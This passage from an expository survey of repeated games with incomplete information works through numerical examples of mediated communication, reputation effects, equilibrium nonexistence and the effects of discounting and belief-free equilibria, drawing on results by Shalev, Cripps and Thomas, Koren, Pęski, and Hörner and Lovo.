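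With one message, player 1 can get a payoff of 2. He always sends message A in state 1, and in state 2 he sends A with probability 2/9 and message B otherwise. After A, player 2 believes the state is 1 with probability 3/4 and is indifferent between j₃ and j₄. He chooses each half the time, which gives player 1 an average of 2. After B, player 2 knows that the state is 2 and chooses j₁, which also gives player 1 a payoff of 2.

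A mediator can raise this to 2.5. If player 1 reports state 1, the mediator recommends j₃ with probability 3/4 and j₄ with probability 1/4. If player 1 reports state 2, the mediator recommends j₁ or j₃ with probability 1/2 each. Either report gives player 1 an expected payoff of 2.5, so he has no reason to lie. When player 2 hears j₃, both states are equally likely and j₃ is a best action. When he hears j₁ or j₄, he knows the state.

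Player 1 couldn't do this alone, because in state 2 he would always send the message that leads to j₃. With a mediator, he makes his report before he knows which recommendation will follow. (If he could commit in advance to a reliable test of the state, as in Bayesian persuasion, he could get 2.8.)

The players can also manage without telling the mediator anything. Suppose player 1 can send message a or b, and before play a device draws one row of this table and shows each player only his own instruction:

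| Probability | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Send b in both states | j₁ after a, j₃ after b |
| 1/4 | Send b in state 1 and a in state 2 | j₁ after a, j₃ after b |
| 1/4 | Send b in state 1 and a in state 2 | j₁ after a, j₄ after b |

Suppose the state is 2 and player 1's instruction is to send a. He doesn't know whether b would lead to j₃ or j₄. Sending b would give him 2 on average, as much as j₁, so he is willing to send a. Following his own instruction is also optimal for player 2, and every action has the same probability in each state as with the mediator.

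In the job-market game, communication and correlated equilibria also give the same payoffs. One message combined with the right private signals can achieve some payoffs that no conversation can, however long it lasts. Forges also notes that four or more players can replace a mediator by conversation alone, while two in general cannot. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a short conversation does as well as a mediator when b is at most 1/8, and even a mediator can convey nothing useful when b is 1/2 or more.

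### When one message is enough

In Salamanca's game, player 1 ranks the actions the same way in both states. Habu, Lipnowski and Ravid (2024), in *Knowing the informed player's payoffs and simple play in repeated games*, show that in repeated games with this property, where player 1's payoffs don't depend on the state, he can get every one of his equilibrium payoffs from a joint plan. He therefore never needs more than one opening message.

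All types of player 1 want the same thing and each can copy any other, so they must all get the same payoff. We can therefore replace the vector a by a single number s. The individual rationality condition, q·a ≥ u(q) for all q, also becomes a single inequality, because u(q) is the same for every q. A silent equilibrium then exists at every belief. Player 1's possible payoffs from silent equilibria at a given belief form an interval, because the players can mix two acceptable patterns of play.

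In Salamanca's game, we can now show that no conversation gives player 1 more than 2. When player 2's belief is below 1/2, silence gives player 1 at most 2. The bi-convex function

f(s, p) = max(s − 2, 0) × max(1/2 − p, 0)

is therefore zero wherever a conversation can end. It is positive at the prior of 2/5 if s is above 2, so no equilibrium there gives player 1 more than 2.

The same reasoning works in general. If some equilibrium gives player 1 s but silence at the prior gives him less, the prior must be an average of beliefs at which silence can give him at least s. Otherwise, we could use a function like f, perhaps with a threshold slightly below s, to rule s out. So player 1 could send messages that each lead to one of these beliefs, but he might then get more than s after some of them.

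To correct this, we make each message less informative by moving the belief it produces towards the prior. Silence gives player 1 at least s at the original belief and less than s at the prior. The interval of possible payoffs can't jump past s as the belief moves, so at some point silence gives exactly s, and we stop there. The new beliefs still average out to the prior if we adjust the odds of the messages. Player 1 now gets s after every message, so he is willing to randomize between them as the plan requires. If silence at the prior gives him more than s, the same argument works with the inequalities reversed.

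When types have different preferences, we have to match several payoffs at once, and making a message less informative may correct one payoff but make another wrong. In the game with state Z, no single message matches them all.

Habu and colleagues also show that the result doesn't extend to player 2's payoffs. Salamanca's game suggests why longer communication can help him. If a joint plan gives player 1 exactly 1.5, player 2 must mix actions after every message, which he is willing to do only at beliefs of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. His payoff is then at most 3.75. But the players can instead hold a fair lottery between a plan that gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and one that gives him 2. The first plan can lead to beliefs of 1/4 and 1 and give player 2 a payoff of 4. The second is the plan with messages A and B, which gives player 2 a payoff of 4.33. Player 1 still expects 1.5, but player 2 now expects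 about 4.17, because each plan lets player 1 reveal more.

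## What if each player knows his own payoffs, or both have private information?

In the games so far, player 2 did not know his own payoffs because they depended on the state. Often, though, people know their own payoffs and are unsure only about the other side's. A firm, for example, knows its own costs but not its rival's. If only player 1 has private information, a game where each player knows his own payoffs is the special case of the standard model in which player 2 has the same payoff matrix B in every state. The most player 2 can guarantee himself is then a single number v, whatever he believes about the state.

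### One revealing message is enough

Shalev (1994), in *Non-Zero-Sum 2-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Known-Own Payoffs*, showed that Hart's long sequences of messages and lotteries add nothing in this case. Players can get every equilibrium payoff of the undiscounted game from a plan in which player 1 announces his type at the start and both then follow a fixed pattern of moves. The payoffs (a, β) are equilibrium payoffs if and only if there is a pattern γ_k for each type k, with a^k = A^k(γ_k), such that:

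1. A^k(γ_k) ≥ A^k(γ_k') for all types k and k', so that no type gains by claiming to be another.
2. q·a ≥ u(q) for every probability vector q, so that player 2 can punish all types at once.
3. B(γ_k) ≥ v for every type k.

Player 2's payoff is β = Σ p^k B(γ_k).

To see why full revelation is enough, take any equilibrium. As in Hart's theorem, play ends in a non-revealing pattern, which may depend on earlier messages and lotteries. For each type k, let γ_k be the probability-weighted average of the patterns its play can lead to. Type k gets the same payoff from γ_k as before, and would get the same payoff as before from copying another type. Player 2 received at least v from each original pattern, so he receives at least v from their average.

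This last step fails if player 2's payoffs depend on the state. In the game with states L and R, the fair lottery between the two plans leads player 2 to play l and m half the time each in state L. If player 1 announced L at once and they followed this average, player 2 would get 3.5. But once he knows the state, he can get 4 by always playing l. When player 2 knows his own payoffs from the start, learning the state never raises the payoff he can guarantee himself.

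Shalev also proved that an equilibrium always exists, and the proof here doesn't need the topology used in the 1995 proof. Let each type choose its favourite pattern among those that give player 2 at least v. Conditions 1 and 3 then hold. For condition 2, take any weights q and let player 1 play the mixed move that secures u(q), while player 2 plays his best reply for his own payoff. The resulting pattern gives player 2 at least v, so every type could have chosen it and likes its own choice at least as much. The payoffs a, weighted by q, therefore add up to at least u(q).

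The prior affects only β. It does not appear in any of the three conditions, so the set of payoffs that player 1 can get is the same for every prior that gives each type positive probability. A type with probability zero imposes no conditions.

### What a tiny doubt can do

Cripps and Thomas (2000), in *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information*, use a version of the battle of the sexes to show how much this matters. Two players want to coordinate, but each prefers a different way of doing so:

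| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Suppose first that both players know these payoffs. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 3/4 by playing Left a quarter of the time, and player 1 can hold player 2 to 3/4 by playing Top three quarters of the time. By the folk theorem, player 1 can get any payoff from 3/4 to 3 in equilibrium. For instance, the players can alternate between the two good outcomes and average 2 each.

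Suppose player 1 may instead be a stubborn type, who gets 1 from Top and 0 from Bottom whatever player 2 does. This type can secure 1 by always playing Top, and any pattern that includes Bottom gives him less, so his pattern must be all Top. Player 2 then gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right, and by condition 3 he must average at least 3/4, so the pattern must be (Top, Left) at least three quarters of the time. The ordinary type can get at least 3/4 × 3 = 9/4 by claiming to be stubborn, so by condition 1 he must get at least that much in every equilibrium.

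He can get exactly 9/4. If he says he is ordinary, the players repeat an eight-period cycle with five periods of (Top, Left) and three of (Bottom, Right), which gives player 2 an average of 7/4. If he says he is stubborn, he always plays Top, and player 2 plays Left in three of every four periods.

So the ordinary type's lowest possible payoff rises from 3/4 to 9/4. Simple alternation is no longer an equilibrium, because it gives him only 2. The highest payoff player 2 can get from the ordinary type falls from 3 to 7/4.

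The jump is just as large if the stubborn type has a probability of one in a million. When player 2 is certain that player 1 is ordinary, he can threaten to play Left only a quarter of the time if player 1 insists on Top. Carrying out this threat against someone who plays Top forever would give player 2 just 1/4 per period, but in equilibrium he never has to do so. If player 1 might be the stubborn type, player 2 will sometimes have to carry out the threat, and he would then do better to give in and play Left.

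The initial probability that player 1 is stubborn affects only how long player 2 takes to learn which type he is facing. Suppose player 2 expects the ordinary type to choose Top with probability 1/2 in each period. Each Top then doubles the odds that player 1 is stubborn. If the initial probability is one in a million, the odds are about even after 20 periods and a thousand to one after 30. If it is one in a billion, reaching the same odds takes only about ten periods longer. These delays don't affect a long-run average, but they matter when players discount the future. Cripps and Thomas show that when the two players are equally patient, the ordinary type's payoff can again be close to 3/4 if the stubborn type is unlikely enough.

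What the other type wants does make a difference. Suppose the stubborn type gets c instead of 1 from (Top, Left), with c between 1 and 2. The ordinary type must then get at least

3(c + 2) / (4(3c − 2)).

This is 9/4 for c = 1, falls to 1.05 for c = 1.5, and is back to 3/4 for c = 2. A stubborn type who also values coordination will accept an occasional (Bottom, Right) if enough of the other periods are (Top, Left). Player 2 gets 3 from each (Bottom, Right), so he can reach his 3/4 with fewer periods of (Top, Left), and the ordinary type gains less by pretending.

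Shalev describes this as a player raising his minimum equilibrium payoff by "sowing doubt" about his own payoffs. A natural question is what happens if both players try it.

### Doubts on both sides

In a 1988 master's thesis at Tel Aviv University, Koren studied the case where each player knows his own payoffs but not the other's. Player 1's type k and player 2's type l are drawn independently, and r^l is the probability of type l. Koren proved that if an equilibrium exists, the players can still get the same payoffs through full revelation, where both announce their types in the first period and then follow a pattern γ_kl that depends on the two announcements.

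Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, give a simpler form of the theorem for games with uniform punishments. This means that a player has one mixed move that holds every type of his opponent to the lowest level he could impose if he knew the type. In the battle of the sexes, playing Left a quarter of the time holds the ordinary type to 3/4 and the stubborn type to 1, and player 2 could not push either any lower. The hiding game has no such move, because player 2 needs Right to punish one type and Left to punish the other. (Without uniform punishments, Koren's theorem relies on approachability.)

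Let m^k be this lowest level for type k. The equilibrium condition for player 1 is that, for all types k and k',

Σ r^l A^k(γ_kl) ≥ Σ r^l max{A^k(γ_k'l), m^k},

where both sums run over player 2's types. Player 2 has to satisfy the same condition with the roles exchanged. The right-hand side is what type k gets by claiming to be k'. He hears player 2's announcement at the same time, and he can then either follow the pattern meant for k' or leave it and accept the punishment. The probabilities r^l no longer drop out, because player 1 must make his claim before he knows whom he is facing.

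Koren found that there may be no equilibrium at all. His example is essentially the battle of the sexes with a stubborn type on each side, so that a stubborn player 2 gets 1 from Right and 0 from Left. Suppose each player is ordinary with probability 0.99, and consider an ordinary player 1 who claims to be stubborn. If player 2 is ordinary, this gives him at least 9/4, as before. If player 2 is stubborn, he can leave the pattern and still get 3/4. He therefore expects at least

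0.99 × 9/4 + 0.01 × 3/4 = 2.235.

An ordinary player 1 who tells the truth gets at most 1 from a stubborn opponent, who always plays Right, so he is willing to tell the truth only if he gets at least 2.247 from an ordinary one. An ordinary player 2 needs just as much. But two ordinary players can't get more than 4 between them in any period, so no equilibrium exists. The same calculation rules out an equilibrium whenever both players are ordinary with probability above 1/2 but below 1. An equilibrium does exist if there is doubt about at most one player.

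A binding contract would help here. Suppose two ordinary players agree to alternate, an ordinary player gives way to a stubborn one, and two stubborn players each stick to their favourite action. Let p be the probability that a player is ordinary. An ordinary player who tells the truth expects 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. If he claims to be stubborn, he gets 3 against an ordinary opponent. Against a stubborn one, he gets 0 if the contract binds him, but 3/4 if he can walk away. Forges and Salomon find that the agreement works for p up to 1/2 if players sign a binding contract before learning each other's types, but only up to 1/5 in the repeated game. Repetition lets players enforce agreements, but a player can still abandon one after learning his opponent's type.

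Even a small p does not guarantee that stricter equilibria exist. In a belief-free equilibrium, a player's strategy must remain a best reply whatever he believes about the other's type. Hörner, Lovo and Tomala (2009) give necessary and sufficient conditions on the players' information for belief-free equilibrium payoffs to exist. In Koren's game, each of two ordinary players would need 9/4 from the other, so no belief-free equilibrium exists, whatever the prior.

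### Who goes to the meeting?

Koren's result may depend on his stubborn types, who have so little to gain from an agreement, so Forges and Salomon study a more ordinary problem. Two members of a university department each gain 1 if at least one of them attends a committee meeting, but attending takes time. A member who stays away keeps that time, which is worth θ₁ to the first member and θ₂ to the second.

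| | Attend | Stay away |
|---|---|---|
| **Attend** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 + θ₂ |
| **Stay away** | 1 + θ₁, 1 | θ₁, θ₂ |

Each player is either normal, with θ below 1, or greedy, with θ above 2. A player can guarantee himself the larger of 1 and θ, and if the other stays away, he can get no more than that, so uniform punishments exist. Forges and Salomon prove that the repeated game has no equilibrium if greedy players value their time highly enough and both players are likely enough to be normal.

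For example, suppose θ is 1/2 for a normal player and 9 for a greedy one, and each player is normal with probability 0.9.

- **How often a greedy player attends.** He can get 9 by always staying away. In any period he gets 1 if he attends and at most 10 if he doesn't, so he will attend at most 1/9 of the time.
- **What a normal player does when he faces a greedy one.** He can get 1 by always attending. He loses 1/2 compared with this whenever nobody attends, and gains 1/2 only when the greedy player attends alone. So nobody attends in at most 1/9 of the periods, and the normal player must attend alone in at least 7/9 of them.
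- **What a normal player gains by pretending to be greedy.** From a normal opponent, he gets at least 1 + 7/9 × 1/2 − 1/9 × 1/2 = 4/3. If the opponent turns out to be greedy, he can attend every meeting and get 1. His expected payoff is at least 0.9 × 4/3 + 0.1 = 1.3.

A normal player who tells the truth gets at most 1.06 against a greedy opponent, so he must get at least 1.32 against a normal one. Two normal players would then need at least 2.64 between them, but they can get at most 2.5, when exactly one of them attends. If the probability of a greedy type approaches zero, each still needs 4/3, for a total of 8/3, which is also more than 2.5.

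Two greedy players still have nothing to gain from an agreement in this game. Forges and Salomon then add a third action that benefits two greedy players if both choose it, and the new game still has no equilibrium.

They attribute the result to players' willingness to wait. When only long-run averages count, a delay doesn't lower a player's payoff, so each normal player would rather wait for the other to admit that he is normal. When players discount the future, a delay does lower their payoffs, and Forges and Salomon construct equilibria in which each normal player holds out for a while and then gives in.

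### When each player's payoffs depend on what both know

If both players have private information and it can affect either player's payoffs, even zero-sum games may lack an equilibrium. Let u(p, r) be the value of the one-shot game when neither player uses his information, where p and r are the probabilities of the two players' types. As Renault explains, the most that player 1 can guarantee in the repeated game is the concavification in p of the convexification of u in r. The least that player 2 can hold him to is the convexification in r of the concavification of u in p. These two amounts may differ because a player who fixes his strategy must in effect reveal his information first, while his opponent can wait and respond. In an example by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, they are −1/4 and 0. A uniform equilibrium would require them to be equal, so this game has none, even though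 the values of its finitely repeated versions converge as the number of rounds grows.

Amitai (1996), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides*, extended half of Hart's theorem to non-zero-sum games in which both players have private information. Player 2 now also has a payoff vector b, with one entry for each of his types, so the process consists of a, b, p and r. Of p and r, player 1's move can change only p and player 2's only r. Whichever row player 1 plays, the average of a over player 2's moves must equal its present value, and the same holds for b with the roles exchanged. Every equilibrium generates a martingale of this kind, which ends where neither player reveals anything more.

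The converse needs an extra condition, which Amitai calls tightness. A game is tight if, for any beliefs and any individually rational payoff vectors a and b at those beliefs, the players have a pattern of moves that gives no type more than its entry in a or b. They need such a pattern for the long stretches between messages. Otherwise a player might earn more during these stretches than he is due at the end, and would try to prolong them.

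In Amitai's example, each player has two equally likely types, and payoffs depend only on these types and player 2's column. Two of the four columns give player 2 a payoff of −10 and player 1 a payoff of 10, and player 2's type determines which two. In the other two columns, payoffs are 0 or 1, and player 2 needs to know player 1's type to choose the better one. The martingale starts at payoffs of 1/2 for each type of player 1 and 1 for each type of player 2. In each period, player 1 either reveals his type or plays an uninformative row, and player 2 reveals his type only after player 1 has. But as long as player 2 hides his type, his column can't depend on it, so every column gives player 1 at least 5 on average. Player 1 would therefore never reveal his type.

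The same payoffs are still possible in equilibrium, because player 1 can reveal his type in the first period. The example shows that some martingales can't be turned directly into equilibrium strategies, but it leaves open whether every payoff at which such a martingale starts is an equilibrium payoff.

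## What changes when the players discount the future?

The two members of the university department could wait for each other for ever, because a delay does not lower payoffs in an undiscounted game. Player 1 could send any finite number of messages for the same reason. With discounting, both waiting and sending messages lower payoffs. If the discount factor is 0.99, the first 10 periods carry almost a tenth of the total weight, and the first 29 carry about a quarter.

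When players are patient, the periods they spend exchanging messages carry little weight in their total payoffs. If the discount factor rises to 0.999, 10 periods of messages carry only 1% of the weight. But more patient players can also wait through a longer opening phase. At 0.999, a phase of 288 periods carries a quarter of the weight, as 29 periods do at 0.99. Without discounting, no opening phase can carry a quarter of the weight, because any phase that ends carries none. This difference creates equilibria that the undiscounted game lacks, and they do not disappear as the players become more patient.

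### When player 1 is much more patient than player 2

In the battle of the sexes, a tiny chance that player 1 is stubborn raised the ordinary type's lowest payoff from 3/4 to 9/4. Cripps and Thomas find that whether discounted games with known own payoffs behave the same way depends on how patient the players are relative to each other.

Suppose player 2's discount factor is fixed and the prior gives every type positive probability. If player 1 is patient enough, his payoffs in every Nash equilibrium are close to payoffs that satisfy Shalev's three conditions for the undiscounted game. Two of these conditions hold for any discount factors, because type k can always copy type k' and player 1 can always ignore the state and secure u(q).

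The remaining condition is that player 2 gets at least v from each type. Suppose player 2 would get clearly less than v from now on against type k. He continues only because he expects more from another type, so his forecast of the next moves must differ noticeably from what type k will do. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1992 that a player who updates by Bayes' rule can make only a limited number of such errors. The limit does not depend on player 1's discount factor, so if player 1 is patient enough, the periods in which player 2 is still learning have almost no weight in player 1's payoff.

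For any given prior, enough patience brings the ordinary type's payoff up to about 9/4. The rarer a type is, the longer player 2 may take to recognise it, and the more patient player 1 must be. No single level of patience is therefore enough for every prior, so the order of the limits matters.

Cripps and Thomas also prove a converse. If a set of patterns satisfies Shalev's conditions strictly, the players can get approximately the same payoffs in equilibrium once both are patient enough, whatever their relative patience. Equal patience therefore doesn't remove these payoffs, but it can add others. (In zero-sum games the roles are reversed. Ehud Lehrer and Leeat Yariv found that payoffs approach the undiscounted value when the players are equally patient, but may not when the informed player is far more patient.)

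### When both players are equally patient

In the battle of the sexes, Cripps and Thomas construct an equilibrium that brings the ordinary type's payoff back down to about 3/4. It relies mainly on (Top, Right), which gives 0 to the ordinary type and to player 2. The stubborn type still gets 1, because he is playing Top. Player 2 accepts (Top, Right) as long as he expects at least 3/4 overall, since player 1 can hold him to 3/4 if he deviates.

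We build the equilibrium backwards from its last phase. The payoffs below are approximate, but they become exact as the discount factor approaches 1.

| Step, working backwards | Ordinary type | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The players end with (Top, Left) for ever | 3 | 1 |
| Before that, they play (Top, Right) for 1/4 of the remaining weight | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Before that, the ordinary type may reveal himself | 2.25 | 1.25 |
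| Before that, (Top, Right) for 2/5 of the remaining weight | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| Before that, the ordinary type may reveal himself | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| Before that, (Top, Right) for 4/9 of the remaining weight | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The ordinary type reveals himself by playing Bottom, with a probability that makes Bottom and Top equally likely from player 2's point of view. After Bottom, the players switch between (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right) in proportions that give the ordinary type the same payoff as playing Top, so he is willing to randomize. The two players' payoffs add up to 4 in each of these cells, so player 2 gets 4 minus the ordinary type's payoff. In the third row, for example, player 2 gets 1.75 after Bottom and 0.75 after Top, an average of 1.25. This gives him a reason to accept more periods of (Top, Right) beforehand.

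If player 1 never plays Bottom, the players play (Top, Right) for about 138 periods when the discount factor is 0.99, and about 1,386 when it is 0.999. In both cases these periods make up three quarters of the total weight. Player 2 then gets only 1/4, which is what he always gets against the stubborn type. He accepts the risk because he is more likely to be facing the ordinary type. In an undiscounted game he would learn player 1's type before the bad periods had any weight, and would then refuse to continue.

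Each chance to reveal ends the waiting with probability 1/2, so the overall probability that Bottom is never played is 1/4. The construction therefore works whenever the stubborn type's probability is at most 1/4, a threshold that does not depend on how patient the players are. If the stubborn type has probability one in a million, the ordinary type's lowest payoff is close to 3/4 for every discount factor near enough to 1, but 9/4 in the undiscounted game.

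The general theorem, which allows any finite number of types, shows that the folk theorem still holds approximately when player 2 has small doubts about player 1's type. Suppose a pair of payoffs, one for player 2 and one for a particular type of player 1, is feasible and strictly individually rational when player 2 knows he is facing that type. If the players are equally patient and patient enough, and that type is likely enough, some Nash equilibrium gives them approximately these payoffs.

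The theorem assumes that each type has a pattern that gives player 2 more than v, and that player 2 could simultaneously hold every type of player 1 strictly below his payoff from his pattern. These assumptions exclude a type whose interests are directly opposed to player 2's. They also exclude the stubborn type in our example, who can never get more than the 1 he can guarantee himself, although the construction still works for him. The theorem covers a stubborn type who gets slightly more than 1 from (Top, Left).

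These are Nash equilibria, so they may rely on threats that a player would not want to carry out. For instance, the stubborn type would have to play Bottom a quarter of the time to punish player 2.

### All the equilibrium payoffs, for any prior

The folk theorem can fail when player 2 is less sure of player 1's type. In *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, Pęski (2008) finds the equilibrium payoffs for every prior when player 1 has two types, player 2 knows his own payoffs and both players are equally patient.

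The central notion is a finitely revealing equilibrium, in which player 1's two types play differently in at most K periods, for some fixed K, while player 2 is still unsure of the state. The last of these periods may come arbitrarily late, and player 1 need not reveal everything. Both players' strategies must also be optimal after every history, given player 2's beliefs, so all threats are credible. The two chances to reveal in the table above follow this pattern, with K = 2.

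Pęski proves that, as the players become more patient, finitely revealing equilibria approximate every Nash equilibrium payoff. The same set of payoffs also results from two conditions that are weaker than equilibrium:

- **Individual rationality.** After every history that can occur, player 2 expects at least v, and player 1's payoffs satisfy q·a ≥ u(q) for every q.
- **Incentive compatibility.** Each type gets the same payoff from all the strategies it might use, and would not do better with any strategy that the other type might use.

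These conditions do not require player 2 to choose a best reply. They also allow player 1 to have a profitable deviation, as long as neither type ever plays it.

When players discount the future, a limited number of revelations is enough, but proving this takes more than the fact that the posterior settles down. The posterior also settles down in undiscounted games, where the four frogs example shows that some payoffs need conversations with no fixed limit on their length.

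Individual rationality also explains why discounting enlarges the set of payoffs. With discounting, player 2 must expect at least v only on average over the types he considers possible. In the undiscounted game he must get at least v from each type separately, because he can learn which type he faces without lowering his payoff.

Let F(p) be the set of payoffs (a, β) that the players can get at belief p. We can build these sets, apart from limit points, using three rules.

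1. If player 2 knows the state, F contains all payoffs that are feasible, incentive compatible and individually rational.
2. Suppose the same vector a appears with β' at one belief and with β'' at another. At any belief between them, F then contains a with the corresponding average of β' and β''.
3. If player 2 is unsure of the state, we may average any point of F(p) with the payoffs from any non-revealing pattern. The result belongs to F(p) if it is individually rational.

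Rule 2 describes a message, as in Hart's theorem, and Rule 3 a period of waiting before the players continue with an equilibrium they already have. In Hart's theorem, the players can average only payoffs that are already individually rational. With discounting, they can also include a pattern such as (Top, Right), which neither player would accept for ever, if later payoffs make up for it.

The rules show which payoffs are possible. To rule out all others, Pęski uses functions l(a, p) that are linear in each variable when the other is fixed. Suppose l is higher than player 2's payoff at every point allowed by rule 1 and for every non-revealing pattern, but an equilibrium at some other belief gives player 2 more than l. If the first period reveals nothing, its payoffs are below l, so the payoffs that follow must exceed l by even more. Only revelation can stop this gap from growing, and player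 1 has a limited amount to reveal. So player 2's payoff can exceed l by at most an amount that vanishes as the players become more patient. Applying this argument between every pair of beliefs, not only between the two certainties, gives exactly the payoffs that the three rules produce.

The theorem assumes full dimensionality, meaning that some payoff vector for player 1 is possible, with room to vary it in every direction, both when player 2 knows that the state is 1 and when he knows that it is 2. Players need this room to adjust later rewards so that each type is willing to randomize.

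### Why more rounds of revelation can help

When each player knows their own payoffs, one message is enough in the undiscounted game. An example in *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting* (Pęski, 2014) shows that one message may not be enough with discounting. In the example, a union bargains with a firm that is either normal or strong. We set the example's parameter to 0.02. Each cell gives the payoffs of the union, the normal firm and the strong firm.

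| | Firm: Weak | Firm: Tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Union: Weak** | 2, 2, 0.04 | 0, 4, 1.06 |
| **Union: Tough** | 4, 0, 0 | −2, −2, 0.94 |

If both sides are tough, the union and the normal firm each lose 2, while the strong firm gets 0.94, which is what it can guarantee itself. In the undiscounted game, the normal firm gets at least 2.52 by copying the strong firm, whatever the prior.

With discounting, the union can hold out for a better deal. Both sides begin by playing Tough. From time to time, the normal firm gives in with a small probability by playing Weak, which gets the union a favourable agreement. If the firm never gives in, the union eventually concludes that the firm is strong and gives way. The union's expected payoff at the start is 0, because the chance of a concession exactly offsets its losses from the conflict.

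Suppose the two types are equally likely and the union sees the same chance of a concession in each round. We can then calculate the normal firm's payoff from Pęski's formulas. It is about 1.30 with one round, 0.79 with two and 0.52 with three. With enough rounds it falls to 0, the lowest level to which the union can hold the normal firm. Splitting up the concessions helps the union because the normal firm expects less when it has more conflict ahead. A firm that gives in early therefore accepts a worse deal than one that gives in late. This leaves more for the union and makes it willing to endure a longer conflict at the start. In the limit of many small steps, a differential equation describes how the normal firm's payoff changes with the union's belief.

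### Equilibria that do not depend on beliefs

The union holds out only if it thinks the firm is likely enough to be normal. *Belief-Free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information* (Hörner and Lovo, 2009) studies a kind of equilibrium that Koren's game lacks. In a belief-free equilibrium, the strategies of the players' actual types form an equilibrium of the game in which both players know the state, and this holds in every state and after every history. Players need not agree on a prior or update by Bayes' rule, and the strategies would remain an equilibrium even if players observed their payoffs.

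Hörner and Lovo allow private information on both sides, and each player's payoffs may depend on both types. They give two necessary conditions:

1. For each type of player 2, player 1's payoffs against that type must satisfy q·a ≥ u(q) for every q, with u calculated from the matrices that apply to that type. The same condition holds with the roles exchanged.
2. For each pair of types there must be a pattern of moves that produces the payoffs, and no type may gain by switching to the pattern meant for another of its player's types, whatever the opponent's type is.

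Conversely, if a pair of payoff arrays is in the interior of the set these conditions define, sufficiently patient players can achieve it in a belief-free equilibrium. When only player 1 has private information and player 2 knows his own payoffs, these conditions amount to Shalev's.

In Hörner and Lovo's construction, players repeatedly announce their types, follow the pattern of play for the announced types, and punish anyone who departs from it. If they announced their types only once, a player who thought the other had lied might prefer not to follow the pattern. With repeated announcements, he expects the other to correct the lie soon, and he would rather follow the pattern until then than face a long punishment.

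Belief-free equilibria do not always exist. In the following example from Hörner and Lovo, only player 1 knows the state, and his payoff comes first in each cell.

| | State 1: Left | State 1: Right | State 2: Left | State 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, −4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 10, −4 |

If player 2 knew the state, he could guarantee himself more than 0, so a belief-free equilibrium must give him more than 0 in each state. The players can then use the cell where he gets −4 at most a fifth of the time, so player 1 gets at most 1/5 × 10 + 4/5 × 1 = 2.8 in either state. But if player 1 tosses a coin between Top and Bottom in every period, he gets 5.5 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2 against Left, and the reverse against Right. His payoffs in the two states always add up to 6, so he gets at least 3 in one of them, which is more than 2.8.

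An ordinary equilibrium doesn't have this difficulty. If the two states are equally likely, players in the undiscounted game can cycle through all four cells, which gives player 1 an average of 3 in each state. Player 2's expected payoff is −1/2, which he accepts because he doesn't know which column to avoid and can't guarantee himself more. He would refuse if he knew the state, so this equilibrium is not belief-free.

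Belief-free equilibria exist in many economic models, including most auctions and standard models of competition between firms. In these models, the players can share the gains so that every type profits, and a player can punish every type of the opponent with a high enough bid or a low enough price.

### Many types and private information on both sides

Pęski's second theorem allows any finite number of types and private information for every player, as long as each knows his own payoffs. It starts with the individually rational payoffs that players can get without revealing anything, then alternates between the two operations from the two-type case, waiting and revelation. Sufficiently patient players can reach every resulting payoff in a finitely revealing equilibrium.

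The theorem needs the extra assumption that an open thread exists to rule out other equilibrium payoffs. A thread assigns equilibrium payoffs to every combination of types the players might announce, with the condition that no player's payoffs depend on his own announcement. Each player is then willing to tell the truth whatever the others' types are. The thread is open if there is some room to vary these payoffs. With two players, threads are essentially the payoffs of belief-free equilibria.

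The proof uses the thread as a target. It starts with payoffs that mix 99% of any Nash equilibrium's payoffs with 1% of the thread's. After one period, the players have received part of the equilibrium payoffs, while the thread's payoffs are all still to come. The ratio of the equilibrium's remaining weight to the thread's is therefore multiplied by δ every period. It starts at 99 to 1, and if δ is 0.99, it falls to 1 to 9 after about 676 periods.

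Once the remaining payoffs are close enough to the thread, the players can reveal everything at once and finish with an equilibrium in which they know each other's types. This limits the number of revealing periods. If the players are patient enough, we can make the thread's initial share as small as we like, so these finitely revealing equilibria approximate the original one. Earlier messages don't interfere with this construction, because a message doesn't change the thread's expected payoffs.

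When only one of two players has private information, a thread always exists, and it is open except in special cases. When both have private information, there may be no thread. Koren's battle of the sexes has none, and Hörner and Lovo show that this remains true if the stubborn types gain slightly more from coordination. The bargaining game above has none either if the union may also be strong. Discounted games without a thread still have equilibria, but it is not known whether finitely revealing equilibria approximate all the payoffs of these equilibria.

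The theorem does apply to competition between firms that don't know each other's costs. In the oligopoly models that Pęski studies, firms can get approximately every equilibrium payoff by revealing their costs at the start. Susan Athey and Kyle Bagwell had found that firms reveal nothing about their costs in the best symmetric equilibrium of a price-setting model. Buyers in that model purchase the same amount at any price up to a fixed limit, so every firm would like to charge that limit, whatever its costs. If a firm's ideal price depends on its costs, an equilibrium in which firms hide their costs is inefficient.

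The most profitable arrangement may still depend on what the firms believe about each other's costs. Suppose two firms are each equally likely to have high or low costs. Total profit is highest if only the low-cost firm produces when their costs differ, and if one firm, chosen by lot, produces when their costs are the same. Say a high-cost firm earns 8 if it produces its own ideal quantity and 1 if it produces the quantity that suits a low-cost firm. If it tells the truth, it gets 4 on average against a high-cost rival and 0 against a low-cost one, so it expects 2. If it claims to have low costs, it gets 1 against a high-cost rival and 1/2 on average against a low-cost one, so it expects 0.75. It therefore expects more from telling the truth when it doesn't know its rival's costs, but if it knew its rival had low costs, it would lie to get 1/2 instead of 0.

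### When players learn the state from private signals

In all these models, at least one player knows something from the start. *Common Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Yamamoto, 2019) studies players who start out equally ignorant and learn separately. For example, two firms in a new market see each other's prices, but each sees only its own sales. Each firm can work out how profitable the market is, but it can't be sure what the other has concluded. It may also want to set a high price just to make the other more optimistic.

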